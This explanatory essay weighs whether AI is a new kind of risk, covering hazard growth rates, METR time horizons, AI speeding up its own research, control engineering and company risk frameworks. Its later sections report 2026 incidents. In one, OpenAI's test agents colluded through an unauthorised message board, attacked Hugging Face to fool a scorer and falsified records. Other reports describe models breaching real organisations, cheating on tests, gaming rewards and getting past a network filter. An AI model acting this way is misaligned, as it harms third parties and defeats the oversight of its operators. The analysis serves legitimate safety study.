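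Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it, and wanted someone to play devil's advocate against the case for safety. Before training a much more capable model, AI companies could similarly state what a catastrophe would require, assume the worst plausible value for each quantity they don't know, as the physicists did in 1946, and let outsiders look for mistakes.

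## Speed: whether harm can outrun the response

Checks like these take time, and a danger can grow in the meantime. In March 2020, Covid infections in Britain doubled about every three or four days, so a government that deliberated for two weeks ended up facing roughly sixteen times as many. If infections had doubled every two years, a two-week delay would hardly have mattered. Whether a hazard counts as fast depends on how its growth compares with the time people need to notice it, agree on what to do, and do it.

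### Growth during the response

If a hazard doubles every *D* months and the response takes *R* months, then by the time the response takes effect the hazard has grown by a factor of

2^(*R*/*D*).

For a response that takes two years, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold |
| 7 months | about 11-fold |
| 24 months | 2-fold |

Halving the doubling time, *D*, squares the growth factor, so a modest error in *D* can greatly change the answer. The growth factors for each stage of the response also multiply. Suppose a hazard doubles every four months, and a government needs six months to notice it, twelve to agree on a rule and six to enforce it. The hazard grows 2.8-fold, then 8-fold, then another 2.8-fold, for a total of 64-fold. If the government had agreed on the rule beforehand, the total would be 8-fold.

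The history of CFCs shows how a partial response can give governments more time to act. Before Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, production of the two main CFCs had been doubling roughly every six years. At that rate it would have more than quadrupled by 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Instead, production in 1987 was about the same as in 1974, partly because the United States had since banned most CFC spray cans.

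Some hazards grow too fast for any response that starts after they appear. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines. But Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and owners who had installed it were protected.

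Slammer also shows where the formula stops working. Ten minutes is about seventy doublings, which would infect far more computers than have ever existed, but the worm ran out of vulnerable machines long before that. A doubling time describes a hazard's growth only until the hazard reaches a limit, and much of the argument about AI is about where those limits are.

### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionate danger

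The best-known doubling time for AI is for the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It is not a value for *D* in the formula, because danger doesn't necessarily double when task length does.

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 300 hours to prepare. A model that improves from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks is still of little use to the attacker, but one that improves from 200-hour tasks to 400-hour tasks might make the attack possible. The danger could stay almost flat for years and then rise sharply, or never rise much because the attacker also needs money, materials or luck.

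Defenders may also get better tools. If attackers' abilities double every four months and defenders' every six, the ratio of attackers' abilities to defenders' doubles every twelve months, since 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Over two years that ratio would grow fourfold, compared with 64-fold if defenders didn't improve. If defenders improve faster than attackers, the ratio shrinks.

The 64 in the table is therefore not an estimate of how much more dangerous AI will be in two years. It is better to ask separately how fast AI's capabilities are growing, how fast people are adopting it, and how fast a particular harm could spread.

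### How fast capability is growing

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

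*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time is only a quarter of *h*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents can complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's 50% success rate near its horizon is an average across tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

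GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and the newest models were ahead of the trend on the institute's own cybersecurity tasks.

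These numbers have become much less precise as models have improved. Lee points out that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether its apparent leap was real. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take a person sixteen hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, caused a different problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For instance, it planted code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated such runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. If the numbers double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

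Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, raises a more basic objection. A computer can score every task in the suite automatically, no other agents compete or cooperate with the model, and few tasks punish a single mistake. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. That goes too far, since a model that fails these tasks probably can't do messier ones either. But his point about mistakes matters a great deal for estimates of danger, because a single mistake, such as setting off an alarm, can end an attempt to cause harm.

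METR tried to address some of these weaknesses in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, some capabilities still grew exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR did see improvement there, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

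The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which shows a less alarming trend. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates a gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the publicly known models have improved quickly but without a clear acceleration. However, the index has no natural unit, so a gain of 14 points can't be converted into a doubling time for any harm.

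### How fast people adopt it

Comparisons of adoption speed usually measure from the first product that ordinary people could buy or use. The figures for computers, the internet and generative AI (which produces text, images or code) come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| Technology | Starting point | Reach in the United States |
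|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's central station, 1882 | About a third of homes after 38 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% of adults after 3 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% of adults after 2 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 40% of adults after 2 years |

Generative AI had the fastest start, but the comparison exaggerates its lead. Families had to get their homes wired for electricity and spend a month's wages or more on a computer, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that most of the 40% who used AI did so rarely, and that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours. They say AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use.

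Firms' use of AI is growing more slowly still. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that pace the share would double in about 28 months, seven times as long as METR's horizon takes to double. Programmers are an exception. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

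### The argument from diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, sets the pace of change. A laboratory can invent a better model in months, but someone then has to build a product around it, and people have to change their habits, organisations and sometimes laws. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each has to learn for itself where AI helps and where it fails.

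Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. "Against Predictive Optimization", an earlier paper which they co-wrote, lists about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods, because people find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat the best chess programs after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a car can't safely make as many mistakes on the road as AlphaZero could make in chess.

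If this is right, *R* is less of a problem than the table suggests, because the hazard grows with use, and use grows slowly enough for regulators and insurers to learn as they go. The Census figures support this view for ordinary business.

The risk of mistakes slows the deployment of AI because the people who deploy it face the consequences. A hospital that misses cases of sepsis faces lawsuits, and a car company that kills a pedestrian may lose its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies have often cut corners on safety when others suffered the harm, as in mining and meatpacking, until regulation held the companies responsible. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers loses almost nothing when it makes an error, and has no reason to wait until the tool is reliable.

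Some harms also need only one user. The Slammer worm spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, so no hospital, bank or government had to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that attackers still face limits outside the AI, such as patched software and alert defenders, and that the answer is to strengthen those limits. That is a sensible policy, but slow adoption doesn't show that the defences will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis.

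The diffusion argument is strong for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as job losses or pupils no longer learning to write, but weak for harms that a small group could cause with a model few other people use.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The other reply to the diffusion argument is that AI companies adopt AI unusually quickly themselves. If their models help build better models, capability could accelerate even while the rest of the economy takes decades to adapt.

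Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before because AI does more of the work. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then. If each doubling is also harder than the last, and the extra difficulty exactly cancels AI's help, every doubling takes 12 months and progress is steady. If the difficulty grows faster than the help, progress slows.

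Anthropic has an internal test in which a model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited the company's numbers. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code each, though the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In informal polls that October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

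Such a gain for individuals can speed up their company by much less than 12 times. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 54% of the original time, so it finishes less than twice as fast. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a true fourfold gain very unlikely.

Anthropic's August risk report found that AI made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgment because the newest models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

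METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

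This conflicts less with Anthropic's August statement than it seems to, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, whereas Anthropic compared its progress with what it would have been without AI. If the company's speed of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without the extra AI help the speed would have been 1.2 times the original. The extra help therefore made the work about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. Anthropic already used some AI before October 2025, so the full effect is probably somewhat larger, and it may well have grown between August and October.

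The METR assessment is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the estimates. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR thinks it may also have underestimated the effect of further automating research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating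 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The calmer trend in Epoch's index doesn't refute METR either, because part of METR's evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

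There is less evidence about what comes next. METR found no major bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident of the result. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant. That fits the November finding about AI-designed evaluations. If a system writes code quickly but can't yet tell which experiments are worth running, people still have to choose them.

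### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

The history of technology contains much larger breaks than a doubled pace. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived all at once. Ten events each brought more than a century's worth. By the same measure, Anthropic's two years of progress in twelve months put it only one year ahead of its old trend.

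The study can't be used to estimate how often technologies jump, because its researchers looked for trends in which they suspected they would find a jump. It does show that large jumps happen, and two of its ten examples show that a jump alone is a poor guide to harm. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was so much larger than any earlier ship that nobody built a longer one for about forty years. It lost money as a passenger liner and changed little about sea travel, because it needed ports and passengers that didn't exist. This is the sort of limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The first nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, and they destroyed two cities within weeks of the first test because a single air force was enough to use them.

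Smooth progress can also outrun the response. The Slammer worm spread without a sudden jump, but its doubling time was very short. People who argue about whether AI's progress is continuous are therefore arguing about how much warning they will get, but they also need to know how quickly anyone could act on that warning.

### How slow the response is

In Orben's account of technology panics, research arrives too late to guide policy. She and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias took this further in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), arguing that technology companies leave much of the study of harm to independent scientists, who have less money and often can't get the data. By the time these scientists have an answer, the product has changed and hundreds of millions of people are using it. Policymakers then wait for strong evidence, which this process is too slow to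 provide, and companies have little reason to change.

The proposed remedies aim to shorten the noticing stage. One is a public registry where people can report harms they have experienced, much as doctors report drug side effects. Another is agreeing on a lower standard of evidence for early action, so that regulators can act before proving cause and effect. A lower standard will produce more false alarms, which are tolerable if the action is mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning or a change to a product's default settings.

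Orben and Matias wrote mainly about products such as social media, but the science of AI risk has the same problem. The International AI Safety Report, backed by thirty countries, was meant to be annual, but its editors had to publish an early update in 2025 because the field was moving too fast, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thought a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades.

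Legislation takes years as well. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force forty months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during that time, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of model that the original draft had barely considered. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 50-fold in forty months. Companies can act much faster, as the pauses of 2026 showed, because far fewer people have to agree.

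Karnofsky suggests borrowing the software industry's habit of releasing an early version and improving it. AI companies already make "if-then commitments", promising specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. The first versions are vague and poorly justified, and he thinks critics should ask how often companies revise them instead of expecting the rigour of a nuclear safety case. In the formula, such a commitment removes much of the time needed to agree, if the company keeps it.

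Setting a threshold in advance doesn't remove the time needed to notice that it has been crossed. Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then. In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in an earlier risk report, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no, though it agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed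 the threshold. Almost four months had passed since 15 July, about long enough for the time horizon to double at the recent rate.

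## Autonomy: whether a technology that acts is a new kind of risk

A threshold such as Anthropic's is useful only if the model stays roughly the same while people measure it and decide what to do. Most hazards meet this condition because they don't react to being inspected. Inspecting and repairing a bridge, for example, doesn't make new cracks form where inspectors are less likely to look.

The strongest argument that AI is a new kind of risk is that it can pursue an aim. Earlier technologies did harm because somebody used them to hurt people, because they broke, or because they had side effects, as CFCs did. AI can do harm in those ways too, but it can also try a second route when the first one fails, and if people try to correct it, it may work around them as it would any other obstacle. It wouldn't need to hate or fear them to do this. A system can't finish its task after somebody switches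 it off, so a good enough planner would have a reason to prevent that, whatever the task.

The argument depends on autonomy, a system's capacity to choose and carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Suppose a computer network has 200 possible gaps, each with an independent 1% chance of being open. A random fault that strikes one of them gets through 1% of the time, but an intruder that tries all 200 has a 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, chance of finding at least one open. Engineers designing against accidents can often rely on the 1% figure, while those designing against intruders need the 87% figure. If a technology can search for gaps by itself, its malfunctions can resemble intrusions more than random faults, and the higher figure becomes relevant to them too.

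### Precedents for each part

A technology that is autonomous in this strong sense acts unprompted, copies itself, adapts, plans and resists control. Each of these behaviors has appeared before in something people made or released.

In 1859 a landowner in Victoria, Australia, released about two dozen rabbits to hunt. By the 1940s the country had hundreds of millions. In 1950 scientists released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years milder strains had taken over and the rabbits were evolving resistance. The virus became much less effective as a control measure, even though the rabbits had no intention of resisting it.

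The Morris worm of November 1988 was a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. Its author, the graduate student Robert Morris, guessed that administrators might block it by making their machines falsely report that they were already infected, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so frequent that copies piled up and stopped perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then online from working. Morris had prepared for one countermeasure, but the worm couldn't develop responses to others, and administrators cleared it within days.

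In the flash crash of 2010, according to the American regulators who investigated it, an investment firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The firm had set it to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. A five-second halt in trading broke the loop, because none of the programs could bypass the halt.

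Corporations come closest to having all five parts. They can pursue an aim for longer than any employee's career and fight people who try to correct them. In 2006 an American judge found that the big tobacco companies had spent half a century deceiving the public about smoking. The East India Company, founded by London merchants in 1600, came to rule much of India with an army of more than 200,000 before the British government took over in 1858.

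| | Acts unprompted | Copies itself | Adapts | Plans | Resists control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits in Australia | Yes | Yes | By evolution | No | By evolution |
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only as programmed |
| Trading programs, 2010 | Yes | No | Within fixed rules | No | No |
| Corporations | Through people | Slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these abilities is new on its own, but nothing people built before AI could plan and resist control with no people inside it. Rabbits and worms spread without anyone's cooperation, but they can't plan. Corporations plan only through people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go to prison. In 1994, for example, the press obtained thousands of pages of one tobacco company's secrets because a paralegal at its law firm had copied them. A company also needs years to hire and train a thousand skilled employees, whereas anyone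 with a model and enough computers can start a thousand copies at once.

Today's AI may not have the full combination. It clearly adapts and plans to some degree, but it is doubtful whether it copies itself or resists control.

### Control as an engineering problem

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that people must therefore lose control. A capable system would still have to acquire power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI system's power depends on what people let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people should work mainly on limiting that power, rather than start by trying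 to perfect the aims of a system that already has great power.

Many of the methods they recommend come from ordinary computer security and safety engineering. A system should have access only to what its job requires. It should stop automatically when it crosses a set limit, people should monitor it, and its actions should be reversible where possible. They don't want a person to approve every step, because the person would start approving steps without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

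These methods can work even against an intruder that searches for gaps. If limiting access reduces the number of possible gaps from 200 to 20, the intruder gets through 18% of the time. It gets through three such barriers 0.6% of the time if they are independent, but they aren't independent if one stolen password opens them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so one that took orders too literally would fail early. A deceptive system might behave well just to pass these early tests,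 but they call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

This is a good argument about systems that wait for permission. A hospital, for example, can keep its scheduling software away from the pharmacy. The argument is weaker if a system can obtain access that nobody gave it, because its power then no longer depends only on what people let it do. Calling something an engineering problem also doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time, since they have been working on fusion power for more than seventy years.

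### People and gorillas

People who doubt that humans could control a more intelligent system often point to what humans did to other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could avoid the same position. The comparison is tempting because humans have all five parts of autonomy and gorillas have no say in what humans do.

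Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Gorillas could never use human minds the way people can use AI, but this difference helps people only if the AI systems they rely on do what they want.

A bigger difference is that gorillas had no part in making humans. Developers design and train an AI system, and they can test it in the same situation a thousand times before anyone depends on it. They can read much of the reasoning it writes down, and they can discard a version that behaves badly. Evolution gave humans hunger, fear and a drive to reproduce, but an AI system need not have anything similar.

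Domestication may be the better comparison. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which mostly obey people. But by selecting for flat faces, breeders also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Training an AI system can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI describes an agent whose training task was to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received full reward, which reinforced the cheating. Developers have an influence over AI that no animal had over early humans, but they can use it well only if they notice what they are rewarding.

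### What happened in 2026

OpenAI found that example while investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, and accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days.

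The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. Judging by their written reasoning, they believed an automated scorer would check their records and fail them for cheating. So they looked for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

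The agents' behaviour is strong evidence that they could adapt and plan. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Another handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 active at the time joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is hard to explain as an instinct for self-preservation.

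The evidence that the agents resisted human control is much weaker. Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. The new agents were probably repeating a habit rather than defying OpenAI, which says that the model behind most of them was trained while agents were already using an unauthorised message board.

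Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could cover and could remove unpublished information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, and they relied heavily on AI to read the records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned its way back to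 the view that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company benefits from that description, though its admission about Opus 4.7 goes against its interests.

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the agents hadn't escaped. But AISI called one sequence its clearest example of an agent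 using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked for its findings to be read with "caution and nuance". Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but that rate comes from a single hacking exercise without the usual filters, so it is weak evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use.

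### Negligence or a new hazard

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". In folk tales, a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, and listeners can blame either the genie or the careless wisher.

OpenAI was repeatedly careless. By the company's own account, its agents began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and two days later the company resumed testing. It noticed signs of the Hugging Face attack only on 19 July, almost a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's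 concession that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, describes the breach as a failure of incident response.

The impossible tasks mattered too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". All this supports Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint that talk of "autonomous" agents distracts from a company's failures.

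But the badly sealed test environment alone didn't cause the attack. An ordinary program given an impossible task would have stopped with an error message or run until somebody switched it off. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". The company has some interest in making its lapse sound historic, but nothing in the table above is quite like it. The Morris worm broke into thousands of computers using methods that its author had chosen, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target and worked out how to reach it.

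Both explanations can be true. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open, the zoo is negligent whether a tortoise or a tiger walks out, but the town needs to know which animal escaped. In England, the keeper of a dangerous animal is generally liable for the damage it does, even if he took every care. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI developers, so a technology's ability to act without instructions doesn't by itself mean that existing institutions can't handle it. The rule works less well if the damage is more than any keeper could pay for, or if even a careful keeper couldn't contain the animal.

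### What would tell them apart

If negligence is the main cause, competent containment should keep such incidents very rare, even as models improve. If AI is a new kind of hazard, some models will get past containment that outside experts had approved, and more often with each generation. The experts have to give their verdict beforehand, because after any escape somebody can find a gap and call it negligence, whichever explanation is true.

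Some existing results favour negligence. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Even that may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If one run in twenty would otherwise go wrong, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in 2,000, or about ten in a batch of 20,000.

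In AISI's tests, by contrast, seven models faced the same challenge, and one of them took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Unless that model had far more runs than the others, the difference must lie partly in the model and not only in the precautions around it. The problem may still be manageable, because developers may be able to train away a trait that varies between models. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it found that its target was real, but each model faced a different scenario, so the company is cautious about seeing a trend.

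Researchers could test more directly for the part of autonomy that the incidents hardly showed by giving agents achievable tasks in a well-sealed environment, ordering them to stop halfway through, and seeing whether any carried on or misled the person giving the order. The most worrying result would be an agent that kept hiding things from people after its task was over, because no scorer or impossible task could explain that.

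Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the most useful questions, including whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives.

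In September, an agent got past OpenAI's network filter after the company had spent two months strengthening its containment. We would expect this if the hazard is new, but unless outside experts had already judged the filter sound, a sceptic can reasonably say it was a bad filter.

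## Combining the criteria into a decision

A sceptic who blames OpenAI's filter and a critic who blames the agent could still agree that OpenAI should run fewer agents until it has a better filter. People can act before they settle what kind of hazard AI is, but they need a way to combine what they know about AI's track record, reversibility, scale, speed and autonomy. AI companies and the European Union already use lists of criteria for this.

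### The official lists

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a danger has to meet four conditions before the company's strictest procedures apply to it:

1. Plausible: people can describe a chain of causes that leads to the harm, and can simulate at least one scenario along it.
2. Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating and large in scale, and perhaps irreversible.
3. Net new: nobody could cause the harm today, as described, without general-purpose AI.
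4. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has nearly the same list and adds a fifth condition, that testers can measure the ability that would cause the harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI credits Meta's framework, so the two lists are not independent. Meta's framework came out two months before OpenAI's, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

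The EU's list is part of a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories, but not Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's part on the most advanced models, gives three essential features of a "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and have an impact that can spread at scale to the businesses and people who use the model. Six other features contribute: the risk may grow with a model's abilities, grow with its reach, develop quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or let a few people or events do disproportionate damage.

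Reversibility, scale and speed all appear in these lists, but the lists differ on autonomy. The Code treats it as a possible source of risk, while OpenAI's framework leaves long-range autonomy and self-replication as subjects for research. None of the lists includes the track record of earlier warnings, although the requirement that a risk be "plausible" partly addresses this by calling for a mechanism that people can examine.

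The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says features like these explain why some AI risks warrant "unique governance measures". This exceptionalism claim is about particular risks, so it is easier to test than one about AI as a whole.

### What "net new" means

"Net new" is a direct test of novelty, but it applies to the harm, whereas people who call AI exceptional are usually talking about the technology. A model can work differently from any earlier technology and still cause no net new harm if criminals could already do everything it helps them do.

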